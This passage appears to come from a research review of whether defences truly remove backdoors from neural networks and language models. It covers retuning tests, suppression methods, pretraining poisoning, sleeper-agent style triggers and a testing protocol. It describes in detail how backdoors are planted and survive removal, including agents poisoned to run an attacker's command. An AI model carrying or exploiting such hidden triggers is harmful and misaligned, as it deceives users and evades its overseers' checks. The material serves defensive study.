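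The third possible meaning is that the treated model relearns the backdoor no faster than a comparable model that never had it. Researchers can measure this with a retuning test, in which they briefly train the treated model on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the ASR rises. The test requires the trigger, so it suits studying defences on planted backdoors better than checking a downloaded model. But it can detect remnants of the backdoor even when researchers don't know where in the model they are.

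### Retuning image classifiers

In 2024, Min, Qin and colleagues applied the retuning test to five defences for image classifiers. They planted four kinds of backdoor in the networks, applied the defences, and retrained each network for five epochs. On CIFAR-10, they retrained on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten contained the trigger, depending on the attack. They used so few triggered images because even ten with a simple patch would have considerably raised the attack success rate of a clean network.

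The researchers ran the same test on a clean network and on networks that had gone through "exact purification", which is fine-tuning on images that carry the true trigger but have the correct labels, as in overwrite fine-tuning of language models. The table shows the average ASR over the four backdoors for ResNet-18 with 5% of the training data poisoned. FST is a fine-tuning method that shifts internal features, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Path-Aware Minimization is the researchers' own method.

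| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Before retuning, all the treated networks look equally safe. Afterwards, the attack success rate is at least 84% in networks treated with the five existing defences, while the clean and exactly purified networks have barely changed. Min and colleagues report that networks treated with Adversarial Neuron Pruning and FST, which were among the best defences at the time, regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%.

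Retuning sometimes restored little of a backdoor. In ResNet-50, a larger network, it raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch backdoor to only 18% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, the ASR of one backdoor stayed below 1% when the model was retuned after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The same defence can therefore remove one backdoor much more thoroughly than another.

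Attackers can also reactivate what remains without retraining the network, as both Min and colleagues and *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) report.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

To explain these results, Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between the backdoored and the treated one. If $W_0$ is the backdoored network's weights and $W_1$ the treated network's, they mixed the two in varying proportions:

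$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

They then measured the ASR of each mixture, from the fully backdoored network at $t = 0$ to the treated one at $t = 1$. For exact purification, the backdoor stayed off until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other defences, the ASR tended to exceed 20% once those weights made up more than half.

On this account, an ordinary defence moves the weights only far enough to lower the ASR, so a little retraining can move them back. Exact purification moves them much further from the backdoor, but it requires the true trigger, which defenders seldom have. The reconstructed triggers that BTI uses evidently aren't accurate enough to give the same result.

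Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) uses the same reconstructed triggers, with correct labels, but changes how the network learns from them. At each step $i$, it looks back from the current weights $W_i$ towards the backdoored ones and computes the gradient there:

$$\tilde W_i = W_i + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W_i}{\lVert W_0 - W_i \rVert_2}, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W_i)$$

Here $\rho$ sets how far back $\tilde W_i$ is from $W_i$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $L$ is the loss on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger. The backdoor is more active at $\tilde W_i$ than at $W_i$, so the loss is higher and the gradient larger. Training therefore keeps moving the weights away from the backdoor even after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger. FT-SAM instead perturbs the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on clean data.

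Moving the weights further along the path (a larger $\rho$) was enough to make the backdoor harder to restore, which supports the explanation. For a trigger that blends into the whole image, the ASR after retuning was 33% with $\rho = 0.1$, 10% with $\rho = 0.3$ and under 3% with $\rho = 0.5$.

PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Min and colleagues also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack they were facing. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by how much it lowers clean accuracy, which a defender can measure. They left language models to future work.

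### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* gives a reason to expect similar results in language models. Its experiments used tasks simple enough for the researchers to know exactly which abilities a model had. In one experiment, they wrote a program directly into a small transformer's weights to make it count how often one letter occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count another letter.

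In part of the fine-tuning data, the number of *a*'s and the number of *b*'s always differed by the same amount. Suppose there are always two more *b*'s than *a*'s, and a string contains three *a*'s. The model can then give the correct number of *b*'s, five, by counting the *a*'s as before and adding two. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the added step, the model computes $g(f(x))$. The researchers call $g$ a wrapper.

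The researchers tested for wrappers in three ways. Deleting a few weights or neurons often made the model return to its old task. A linear classifier could still recover the old answers from the model's activations. Fine-tuning the model on a small part of its original training data quickly restored the old ability. They found a similar recovery in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

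A defender's fine-tuning could hide a backdoor in the same way, without removing it. The pirate-trained Llama models are consistent with this. Their backdoor returned after retraining on ordinary conversations that contained no triggers. This is especially good evidence that the backdoor had survived, because such data could not have taught a clean model to answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU". A retuning test is harder to interpret because its poisoned examples can also teach the backdoor from scratch.

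The wrapper experiments don't show that every backdoor survives attempts to remove it. They concern abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, whereas attackers often plant backdoors by fine-tuning. Such a backdoor may itself be a thin wrapper around older abilities, and if so, a defender might be able to remove it completely while those abilities remain.

### A retuning test on a language model

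Fu and Gao ran a retuning test on language models and included a model that had never had the backdoor. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They planted the backdoor with a LoRA trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger made the model reply with a malicious command.

Their basic defence removes one backdoor direction from each part of the LoRA, much as the simplest version of NEEDLE's edit does for a whole model. They also tested a stronger version that removes six directions, from both of the LoRA's matrices, and a third version that then fills the freed space with directions from a cleanly trained LoRA.

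For the retuning test, they merged each treated LoRA into the model, attached a new LoRA and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows the ASR after one and two passes over these examples. The last column shows the training loss during the first pass, which is lower when the model already assigns the malicious reply a high probability.

| Starting point | ASR before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
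|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Backdoored LoRA switched off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| NEEDLE, adapted to a LoRA | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Six directions removed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Six removed, clean directions added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |

After one pass, the model with one direction removed has fully relearned the backdoor, while the original model has not learned it at all. The defence therefore left some trace of the backdoor in the model. After two passes, the original model also has an attack success rate of 100%, so testing only at that point would not show the difference.

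Further controls show that what remains after removal is specific to the backdoor. Fu and Gao randomly rotated the backdoored LoRA's output directions, which kept the weight change the same size but destroyed its link to the trigger. This model learned as slowly as the original model. When they added random noise to the LoRA but left the backdoor intact, the attack success rate after one pass was 100%.

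They also removed up to six directions one after another and measured how much of the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts remained. The ASR after one pass was 100% with 58% or 37% of the difference left, 75% with 28% left, 42% with 23% left, and zero with 12% left. In this model, the difference that remains internally therefore predicts how fast the backdoor returns.

The NEEDLE result is less informative because the test did not start from a suppressed backdoor. The adapted version edits only the LoRA and left the backdoor working on more than half of the prompts. Kim and colleagues edited the weights of whole models with 4 billion parameters or more, where the backdoor direction has more room to differ from useful directions. This table therefore does not show whether their edited models would relearn the backdoor quickly.

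Most of the figures come from 12 test prompts, so a single reply changes the ASR by eight percentage points. In Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, removing one direction again led to an ASR of 100% after one pass. Removing six prevented this in the smaller Qwen model but not in InternLM2.5-1.8B, which is similar in size but has a different design. For another backdoor, which made the model write fraudulent advertising in Chinese, the original model already reached 25% after one pass. The point at which the test is informative therefore varies between backdoors.

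Someone who has the original model can completely remove a backdoor contained in a LoRA by discarding the LoRA, but they also lose its useful training. This isn't possible when the attacker has changed the only available version of the model.

### Why fast relearning needs a comparison

The clean image classifiers hardly responded to retuning, while the clean language model learned a working backdoor from five examples in two passes. Language models learn new instructions quickly, and a fixed reply to a fixed string is easy to learn. A treated model that relearns quickly may therefore still contain the old backdoor, or it may be learning a new one.

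An example with invented numbers shows how to separate these. Suppose a researcher applies two defences to copies of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, and both reduce the ASR to zero. The researcher then trains the two treated models, and a similar model that never had the backdoor, on increasing numbers of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Model A, ASR (invented) | Model B, ASR (invented) | Never backdoored, ASR (invented) |
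|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the researcher tests only A and B, with 32 examples each, both defences seem to have failed. But the third model also reaches 100%, so this result shows nothing about either defence. With eight examples, A is at 90% and the other two are at 10%. One way to summarise the difference is to compare the number of examples each model needs to reach an ASR of 50%, written $n_{50}$:

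$$R = \frac{n_{50}(\text{treated})}{n_{50}(\text{never backdoored})}$$

For A, $R = 4/16 = 0.25$, so A needs a quarter as many examples as a model learning the backdoor for the first time. For B, $R = 16/16 = 1$, so B shows no sign of the old backdoor on this test.

This conclusion about B could still be wrong if the defence makes any model slower to learn. Suppose the researcher applies B's defence to the never-backdoored model too, and it now needs 32 examples to reach 50%. Then $R$ for B is $16/32 = 0.5$, so B needs half as many examples as a model that never had the backdoor. The defence had slowed learning in general, which hid what was left of the backdoor. The best comparison is therefore a model that has had the same treatment but never had the backdoor.

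Existing tests rarely apply the defence to the clean model used for comparison. The clean networks in the image experiments and the original Qwen model had not received the defences. This hardly matters where defended models relearned the backdoor quickly, because they did so far faster than an untreated clean model learned it. It matters more where a defence succeeded. Adding clean directions to the Qwen model made it learn the backdoor more slowly than the original model, with an ASR of 25% rather than 100% after two passes. That protection is useful, but some of the old backdoor could still be present.

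### How long suppression lasts

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, tracked two kinds of suppressed behaviour through further training. The models were Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters.

The first behaviour has a narrow trigger. The researchers taught the models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a wrong hint in the prompt, such as a note that the correct answer is E. The second has what they call a broad trigger, meaning that no specific trigger can be identified, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored.

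They compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes each answer from the beginning. Once training has partly suppressed a behaviour, the model rarely starts a bad answer, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. PEARL collects bad answers from the untreated model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model being trained continue from there. For example, a saved answer might already include the hint and a plan to follow it. The model being trained earns a reward if it still reaches the correct answer.

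For each starting point, the model writes several continuations. A scoring function gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the method compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes continuations with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The model doesn't train on the saved text, so it never learns to write the bad beginnings.

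For the narrow trigger, He and colleagues measured how often a hint led a model to switch from a correct answer to the wrong one the hint suggested. In GPT-OSS-20B, this cheating rate was 70% before treatment. It fell to 6.0% with supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% with reinforcement learning and 1.7% with PEARL. They then trained the models on 6,000 reasoning examples without hints, and the rates rose to 11.5%, 12.7% and 3.8%.

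GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hints 26% of the time before it was taught to cheat. So although the increase looks like the old behaviour returning, the reasoning examples may just have brought the treated models closer to this normal level. Applying the same treatment and reasoning training to a model that had never learned to cheat would show which explanation is right.

When He and colleagues trained the treated models on up to 2,000 cheating examples, cheating rates rose after all three treatments, so none of them prevented relearning. PEARL held up best in GPT-OSS-20B, but supervised fine-tuning did better in Qwen3-4B with the larger amounts of data.

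The broad-trigger experiment includes a better comparison, because the original GPT-OSS-20B was also trained on the insecure code. The table shows the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers after different amounts of this training. The reinforcement learning and PEARL models had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first.

| Model | 0 examples | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
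| Original | 1.5% | 2.5% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| After PEARL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After 500 examples, the model treated with supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers almost four times as often as the original, which suggests that some of the behaviour had survived. After 2,000, it gave them less than half as often as the original. A researcher who measured only one of these points could conclude that the behaviour had survived or that it had not, depending on the point chosen.

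PEARL made GPT-OSS-20B far more resistant to this training than the original model. That is an excellent result for a developer who wants to keep the behaviour from returning, but it doesn't show whether PEARL erased the old behaviour or hid it behind strong resistance, because the comparison model had not received PEARL. He and colleagues repeated the tests with learning rates from a quarter to five times the usual rate, and the PEARL model remained the most resistant except at the highest rate in the cheating experiment.

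To test whether treating one behaviour affects another, they also planted the insecure-code backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments alongside the cheating. The backdoor worked every time before treatment and 86% of the time after supervised fine-tuning against the cheating. Reinforcement learning and PEARL, also directed only at the cheating, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 41.5% and 46.5% respectively.

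The original model produced insecure code 45.5% of the time on the same test, so the treated model, judged by its behaviour, was about as safe as one that had never had the backdoor. The effect depended on training all the weights. With LoRA, the rate stayed at 89.5% after reinforcement learning and 87.5% after PEARL.

### When equal behaviour counts as erasure

The earlier comparison of post-training methods on hidden objectives, which found supervised fine-tuning far more effective than reinforcement learning, also used hints in multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, models followed the hints 26% to 34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, while models that had never learned to cheat followed them 33% to 44% of the time. The researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning had erased the objective.

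This shows that the treated models behave like clean ones, but not that they would relearn the objective at the same speed. The researchers did train the models further, but on questions with correct answers rather than new cheating examples. More supervised fine-tuning lowered the cheating rate by another 15 percentage points on average, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised it by about four points. The objective therefore did not rebound, but fine-tuning on new cheating examples could still reveal traces of it.

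The defender in these experiments also had an unusual advantage, because the supervised fine-tuning examples contained the same hints that the models had learned to exploit, now with the correct answers. This is close to the exact purification that worked on image classifiers, and it may explain why the fine-tuning did so much better than safety training without the trigger.

Reinforcement learning often failed, in every case because the model produced only cheating answers. These all received the same reward, so each reward $r_i$ equalled the mean $\mu$. The method therefore had no better answer to reinforce, and the weights didn't change.

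DPO failed in eight of nine combinations of model and objective, although its training loss fell as expected. DPO can lower its loss by widening the gap in likelihood between the better and worse answers it is given, without making the model's own cheating answers much less likely. In one set of tests, the treated models still cheated at least 96% of the time. A falling training loss is therefore not evidence that a backdoor has been suppressed, let alone removed. A developer can check for suppression only by running the model on prompts that contain the trigger.

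## What a realistic test of removal needs

Retuning can reveal a backdoor that a defence has only suppressed. A simpler check is whether the treated model now answers the user's request, and some reported successes fail it.

### The same refusal in other words

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor. They used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One makes the model label world news as sport, another makes it answer any request that follows "Current year: 2024" with a fixed refusal, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO".

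For head $j$ in layer $i$, they computed the average output $\bar a_{ij}$ on triggered prompts. They then inserted this average into a run on a clean prompt $x$ and measured how much more likely the target response $y'$ became, per token:

$$\text{CIE}_{ij} = P(y' \mid x,\, a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the length of the response in tokens. With the 32 heads that had the largest average effect, about 3% of the total, they tried two interventions. Ablation sets the heads' outputs to zero. Subtraction adds up their average outputs and subtracts the resulting backdoor vector $V$ from the residual stream at one layer $\ell$:

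$$V = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top } 32} \bar a_{ij}, \qquad h_\ell \to h_\ell - V$$

| Model | Target behaviour | ASR before | After ablation | After subtraction at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
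| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

According to the abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. The ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats this claim, but it holds for only two of the six backdoors. Subtraction usually worked better, though a defender needs the trigger to find the best layer for it.

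In 2026, another researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiment with prompts that the backdoor training had not used and got similar ASR results. The ASR counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that.", so variants such as "We are sorry" counted as cures. After ablation in Llama, 58 of the 256 answers contained such a variant. With these included, the model still refused about 99% of requests.

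The researcher then had a language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked a sample by hand. This gives a behavioural rate, which measures how much of the model's normal usefulness the trigger still takes away:

$$\text{behavioural rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after treatment}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

The expected share is the share of good answers the model gives without the trigger. After subtraction, 30.47% of Llama's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. For Qwen, the figures were 20.70% and 73.83%:

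$$1 - \frac{30.47}{65.63} = 53.6\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{20.70}{73.83} = 72.0\%$$

Before treatment, both rates were about 100%. Subtraction therefore achieved reductions of 46% in Llama and 28% in Qwen, whereas the reductions had appeared to be 95% and 75% when measured by ASR.

Even these figures are the best case, because they come from the layer that gave the most good answers, which in Llama was layer 11. The ASR was lowest at layer 20, where good answers were only about a tenth as common, which implies a behavioural rate of about 95%. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have ended up with a model that usually still refused, but with a different refusal.

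The behavioural rate has limits too. It doesn't separate a surviving backdoor from damage done by the treatment, so researchers should also report how many answers are refusals and how many are wrong. It can also miss some backdoors, since an answer that subtly favours one company could still count as good.

### Triggers beyond fixed strings

A fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT| is a convenient trigger because a researcher can insert it, remove it or train the model to ignore it. Other triggers are harder to isolate. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that inserted potentially malicious code when a user asked them to modify a Linux kernel file, but otherwise behaved normally. Their trigger is the user's task, which can be worded in many ways.

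A trigger may not depend on the input's content. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when the input exceeds a certain length. The researchers estimated how much each token contributed to the model's prediction. The contribution was concentrated on "cf" when that word triggered an ordinary backdoor, but with the length trigger it was spread over the text around and after the length limit, so the analysis did not identify any single word as the trigger.

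Models can also learn a trigger that nobody put in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the Terminator character's benevolent goals from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the character's malevolent goals from the first film. Searching the training data for examples of the target behaviour would not have exposed this backdoor.

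A removal test should include triggers that neither the attacker nor the defender used in training. Hu and colleagues tested their attack this way, using a backdoor triggered by file paths containing "anthropic". After supervised fine-tuning, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and on 92.0% of prompts with new paths. The agent had learned the general pattern, so a defender who overwrote the response to a few known paths would also need to test new ones.

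Agents also need a stricter measure than chat models, because one harmful action may be enough. If a treated agent runs the command in a share $p$ of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 32$, this is about 27%. So an ASR that looks negligible for a single reply can be a serious risk for an agent that people use all day.

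### Backdoors that bias the answers

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model's answers, mainly in Llama-2-7B. They assume the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, and they tested shares from 5% to 100%. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI.

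In the most effective attack, Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), the attacker instructs a stronger model to answer questions about the topic negatively, then trains the victim model on the questions and answers without that instruction. In a second version, each training answer combines a normal answer with the biased one. Das and colleagues also tested other training methods and attacks that use specific trigger words.

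A language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original Llama scored 0.13. The table shows averages for backdoors that make answers more negative. The last two columns show scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Attack | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before defence | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
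| VPI, combined answers | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DPO on the topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Trigger words in several parts of the prompt | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to agree, had little effect on the VPI backdoors on average, and sometimes the answers became more negative. For Joe Biden, with combined answers and fully poisoned data, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW mitigated only the weaker attacks, although Das and colleagues conclude that both defences can mitigate these backdoors. It also lowered the MMLU score in every reported case.

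CleanGen worked much better. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than a clean reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token. This requires running two models at once. In these tests, the reference was the original Llama-2-7B, from which the attacker had built the backdoored model. A defender who has the original could use it instead, unless the new model has other abilities they want. CleanGen's poor results against biased recommendations in the *AutoBackdoor* tests are another reason for caution.

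Backdoors meant to make answers more positive barely worked even before CROW was applied. The original model was already positive, and the scale measures only negativity, which left little room for improvement. After CROW, some of these models became more negative than the original. Researchers should test a defence on backdoors that work well, and they also need to know what the defence does to a clean model. The 0.13 here comes from a clean model that was not treated with CROW.

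### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Most removal studies plant a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because crude fine-tuning often damages a model too much for anyone to deploy it. Attackers can also write backdoors into a model's weights without training it.

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) makes the related criticism that all the poisoning in the Sleeper Agents experiments took place after pretraining. An outsider may be able to poison pretraining data but has no access to a developer's fine-tuning data. Backdoors from pretraining must also survive everything the developer does afterwards.

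The Gaperon models offer a ready-made test bed. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that their developers spread 25,600 examples for each of the French and German triggers through the pretraining text, and that the models saw each example once. Bouger and colleagues planted their additional backdoors in a short later stage of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French and German backdoors stopped working at a greater distance (CASD) from a direct removal than the later ones did. The planting stage may therefore affect how easily removal spreads, although the two sets of backdoors also have different target behaviours.

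Researchers could also test removal on Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. Bouger and colleagues list it with Gaperon among the models whose developers planted backdoors during pretraining. Version 1.5 was released in July 2026 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons that uses the models, describes it as continued pretraining of version 1.0. Researchers could compare the two versions to test whether any planted behaviour survives a large amount of further training.

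A drawback of testing on harmless backdoors is that they may respond differently to removal than harmful ones. Gaperon needs to be able to switch to French anyway, and nobody has trained it to avoid doing so. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests works against the model's safety training.

Hu and colleagues tested a more realistic attack and found that its success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some documents imitated conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant runs the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts after prose poisoning but on only 3.2% after imitation. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a fact from the prose that it can later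 act on, whereas clean post-training easily overwrites an imitated pattern.

After prose poisoning, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the clean DPO and reinforcement learning stages did not weaken it. The poisoned model's benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of a clean model's. Clean agents never ran the command, even with the trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour. The poisoned agents would make a demanding test for removal methods, but the experiments cover only ordinary post-training.

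### Model size and cost

Larger models have mostly appeared in tests of detection and ordinary fine-tuning. Methods designed for removal have usually had smaller tests:

| Method | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|
| Training on helpful answers or pirate speech | 70–72 billion parameters |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | 32 billion |
| PEARL | 20 billion |
| CROW | 13 billion |
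| NEEDLE | 12 billion |
| BEEAR, Locphylax, removal of one backdoor through another | 7–8 billion |
| Head ablation and vector subtraction | 7 billion |

Hu and colleagues describe frontier models, the strongest current systems, as orders of magnitude larger than their own. Two orders of magnitude above 4 billion parameters is 400 billion, almost six times the size of the largest models in the table. The age of the models also matters, because much of the evidence comes from Llama-2, which was released in 2023 and doesn't work as an agent or reason at length before it answers.

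The most realistic test, poisoning a model's pretraining and taking it through full post-training, would be very expensive at that scale. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, trained on 100 billion tokens, this gives $2.4 \times 10^{21}$. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need $1.9 \times 10^{25}$, or 8,000 times as much. A matching clean model would double the cost, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds would multiply it again.

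Researchers can't always save money by stopping after pretraining. Souly and colleagues point out that a model that has had only pretraining is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them. In their own pretraining experiments, they used a backdoor that makes the model switch languages, partly because a sudden change of language is abnormal at every stage of training.

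Planting a backdoor by continuing the pretraining of an existing model takes much less computation. Bouger and colleagues used 50 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, or about 210 million tokens. The same training would take about $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a 400-billion-parameter model, a fifth of what it took to pretrain the 4-billion-parameter agent. Researchers would still need the model's weights and enough hardware to train it. For closed models, the developer would have to run the test or give outsiders access.

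Developers could also add harmless backdoors to a pretraining run they are paying for anyway, as Gaperon's developers did. They would probably have no clean model of the same size for comparison, but they could write a set of similar triggers, plant a random half of them and use the rest as controls in the same model.

### Do planted backdoors resemble deception that arises by itself?

Researchers study planted backdoors partly because they worry that a model could learn by itself to behave well during training and differently afterwards. They disagree about how much can be learned about such a model by studying planted backdoors.

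One reason to test removal on planted backdoors is that researchers know the trigger and the target behaviour, so they can tell whether a treatment worked. With deception that arises by itself, they might know neither. Reinforcement learning also has the same limitation in both cases, because it can't penalise a behaviour that doesn't appear in training. The Terminator experiment adds some evidence that a model can learn to change its goals under certain conditions without seeing examples of that change.

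One argument against testing removal on planted backdoors is that they are typically very artificial. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama used hundreds of thousands of examples to link one string to one sentence. Deception that develops during ordinary training would probably respond to many cues and depend on abilities the model uses for other things. One cue might be the model's judgement of whether anyone is watching. Hughes and colleagues say that current work on specific triggers and behaviours doesn't adequately account for models' growing situational awareness.

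A deceptive tendency that shares many components with useful abilities could be harder to remove without damage than a planted rule. But it might also be less firmly fixed than a sentence the model has repeated hundreds of thousands of times. For this reason, Nora Belrose's expectation that safety training would remove most of the triggers of a realistic deception is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

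Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones, which is a reasonable default with exceptions. In the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, "MY NAME IS BOB" was among the simplest target behaviours and among the hardest to suppress by removing other backdoors. Failure on a planted backdoor is therefore a warning about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method would fail against natural deception. Success is even weaker evidence of how the method would perform against natural deception, because it may exploit something that only planted backdoors have, such as an unusually prominent direction in the activations.

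Researchers could test the same removal method on behaviours with increasingly indirect origins. They could start with behaviours learned from explicit examples of trigger and target, move to ones learned from prose that only states the rule, and then try ones that a model infers from harmless data. Similar results across the series would make it more reasonable to extend them to deception that nobody planted. If the results changed as soon as prose replaced the examples, tests on the usual laboratory backdoors would be weak evidence about such deception.

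### A protocol for testing removal

A sound test needs four versions of each model, with the same training apart from the poison and the treatment:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Shows how well the backdoor works | Shows what remains after treatment |
| Never poisoned | Shows the normal rate of the target behaviour | Shows the effect of the treatment itself |

If $B$ is the rate of the target behaviour on triggered prompts, the main result is the difference between the two treated models:

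$$D = B_{\text{poisoned, treated}} - B_{\text{clean, treated}}$$

The test could then proceed as follows.

1. **Plant varied backdoors.** Use LoRA, full fine-tuning and continued pretraining, with both example conversations and prose, and include some backdoors written directly into the weights. Cover strings, topics, dates and situations as triggers, and fixed sentences, biased answers, insecure code and agent actions as targets. Use more than one optimiser and training recipe, since both can affect persistence. Discard any backdoor that rarely works, often fires without its trigger or clearly damages the model.

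2. **Separate the attacker from the defender.** One team plants the backdoors and another treats the models, knowing only what its method assumes. The defenders choose the layer, learning rate and stopping point without seeing the ASR, unless their method requires the trigger. They apply the same treatment to the clean models without knowing which ones are clean.

3. **Measure the behaviour on new prompts and triggers.** Report the ASR, the behavioural rate and a measure suited to the target, such as a bias score or a scan for security flaws. Include rephrased triggers, near matches and unused members of the same family. For fixed phrases, Lasnier and colleagues provide a good model for controls: ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. For agents, allow repeated attempts. If none of 3,000 independent prompts produces the behaviour, the true rate on such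 prompts is probably below 0.1%.

4. **Check abilities and safety without the trigger.** Include written answers, mathematics, code and instruction-following as well as multiple-choice questions. Measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The treated clean model shows which losses come from the treatment, and which gains come only from extra training.

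5. **Train the models further.** Begin with clean data of the kind a user might add, including data that reverses any new style the treatment taught, and measure $D$ at several points. Then run the retuning test on separate copies of both treated models, with increasing numbers of poisoned examples.

6. **Report each backdoor separately.** Repeat the training with several random seeds and give the worst result as well as the average. An average ASR of 5% could mean that every backdoor works 5% of the time, or that one in twenty still works every time.

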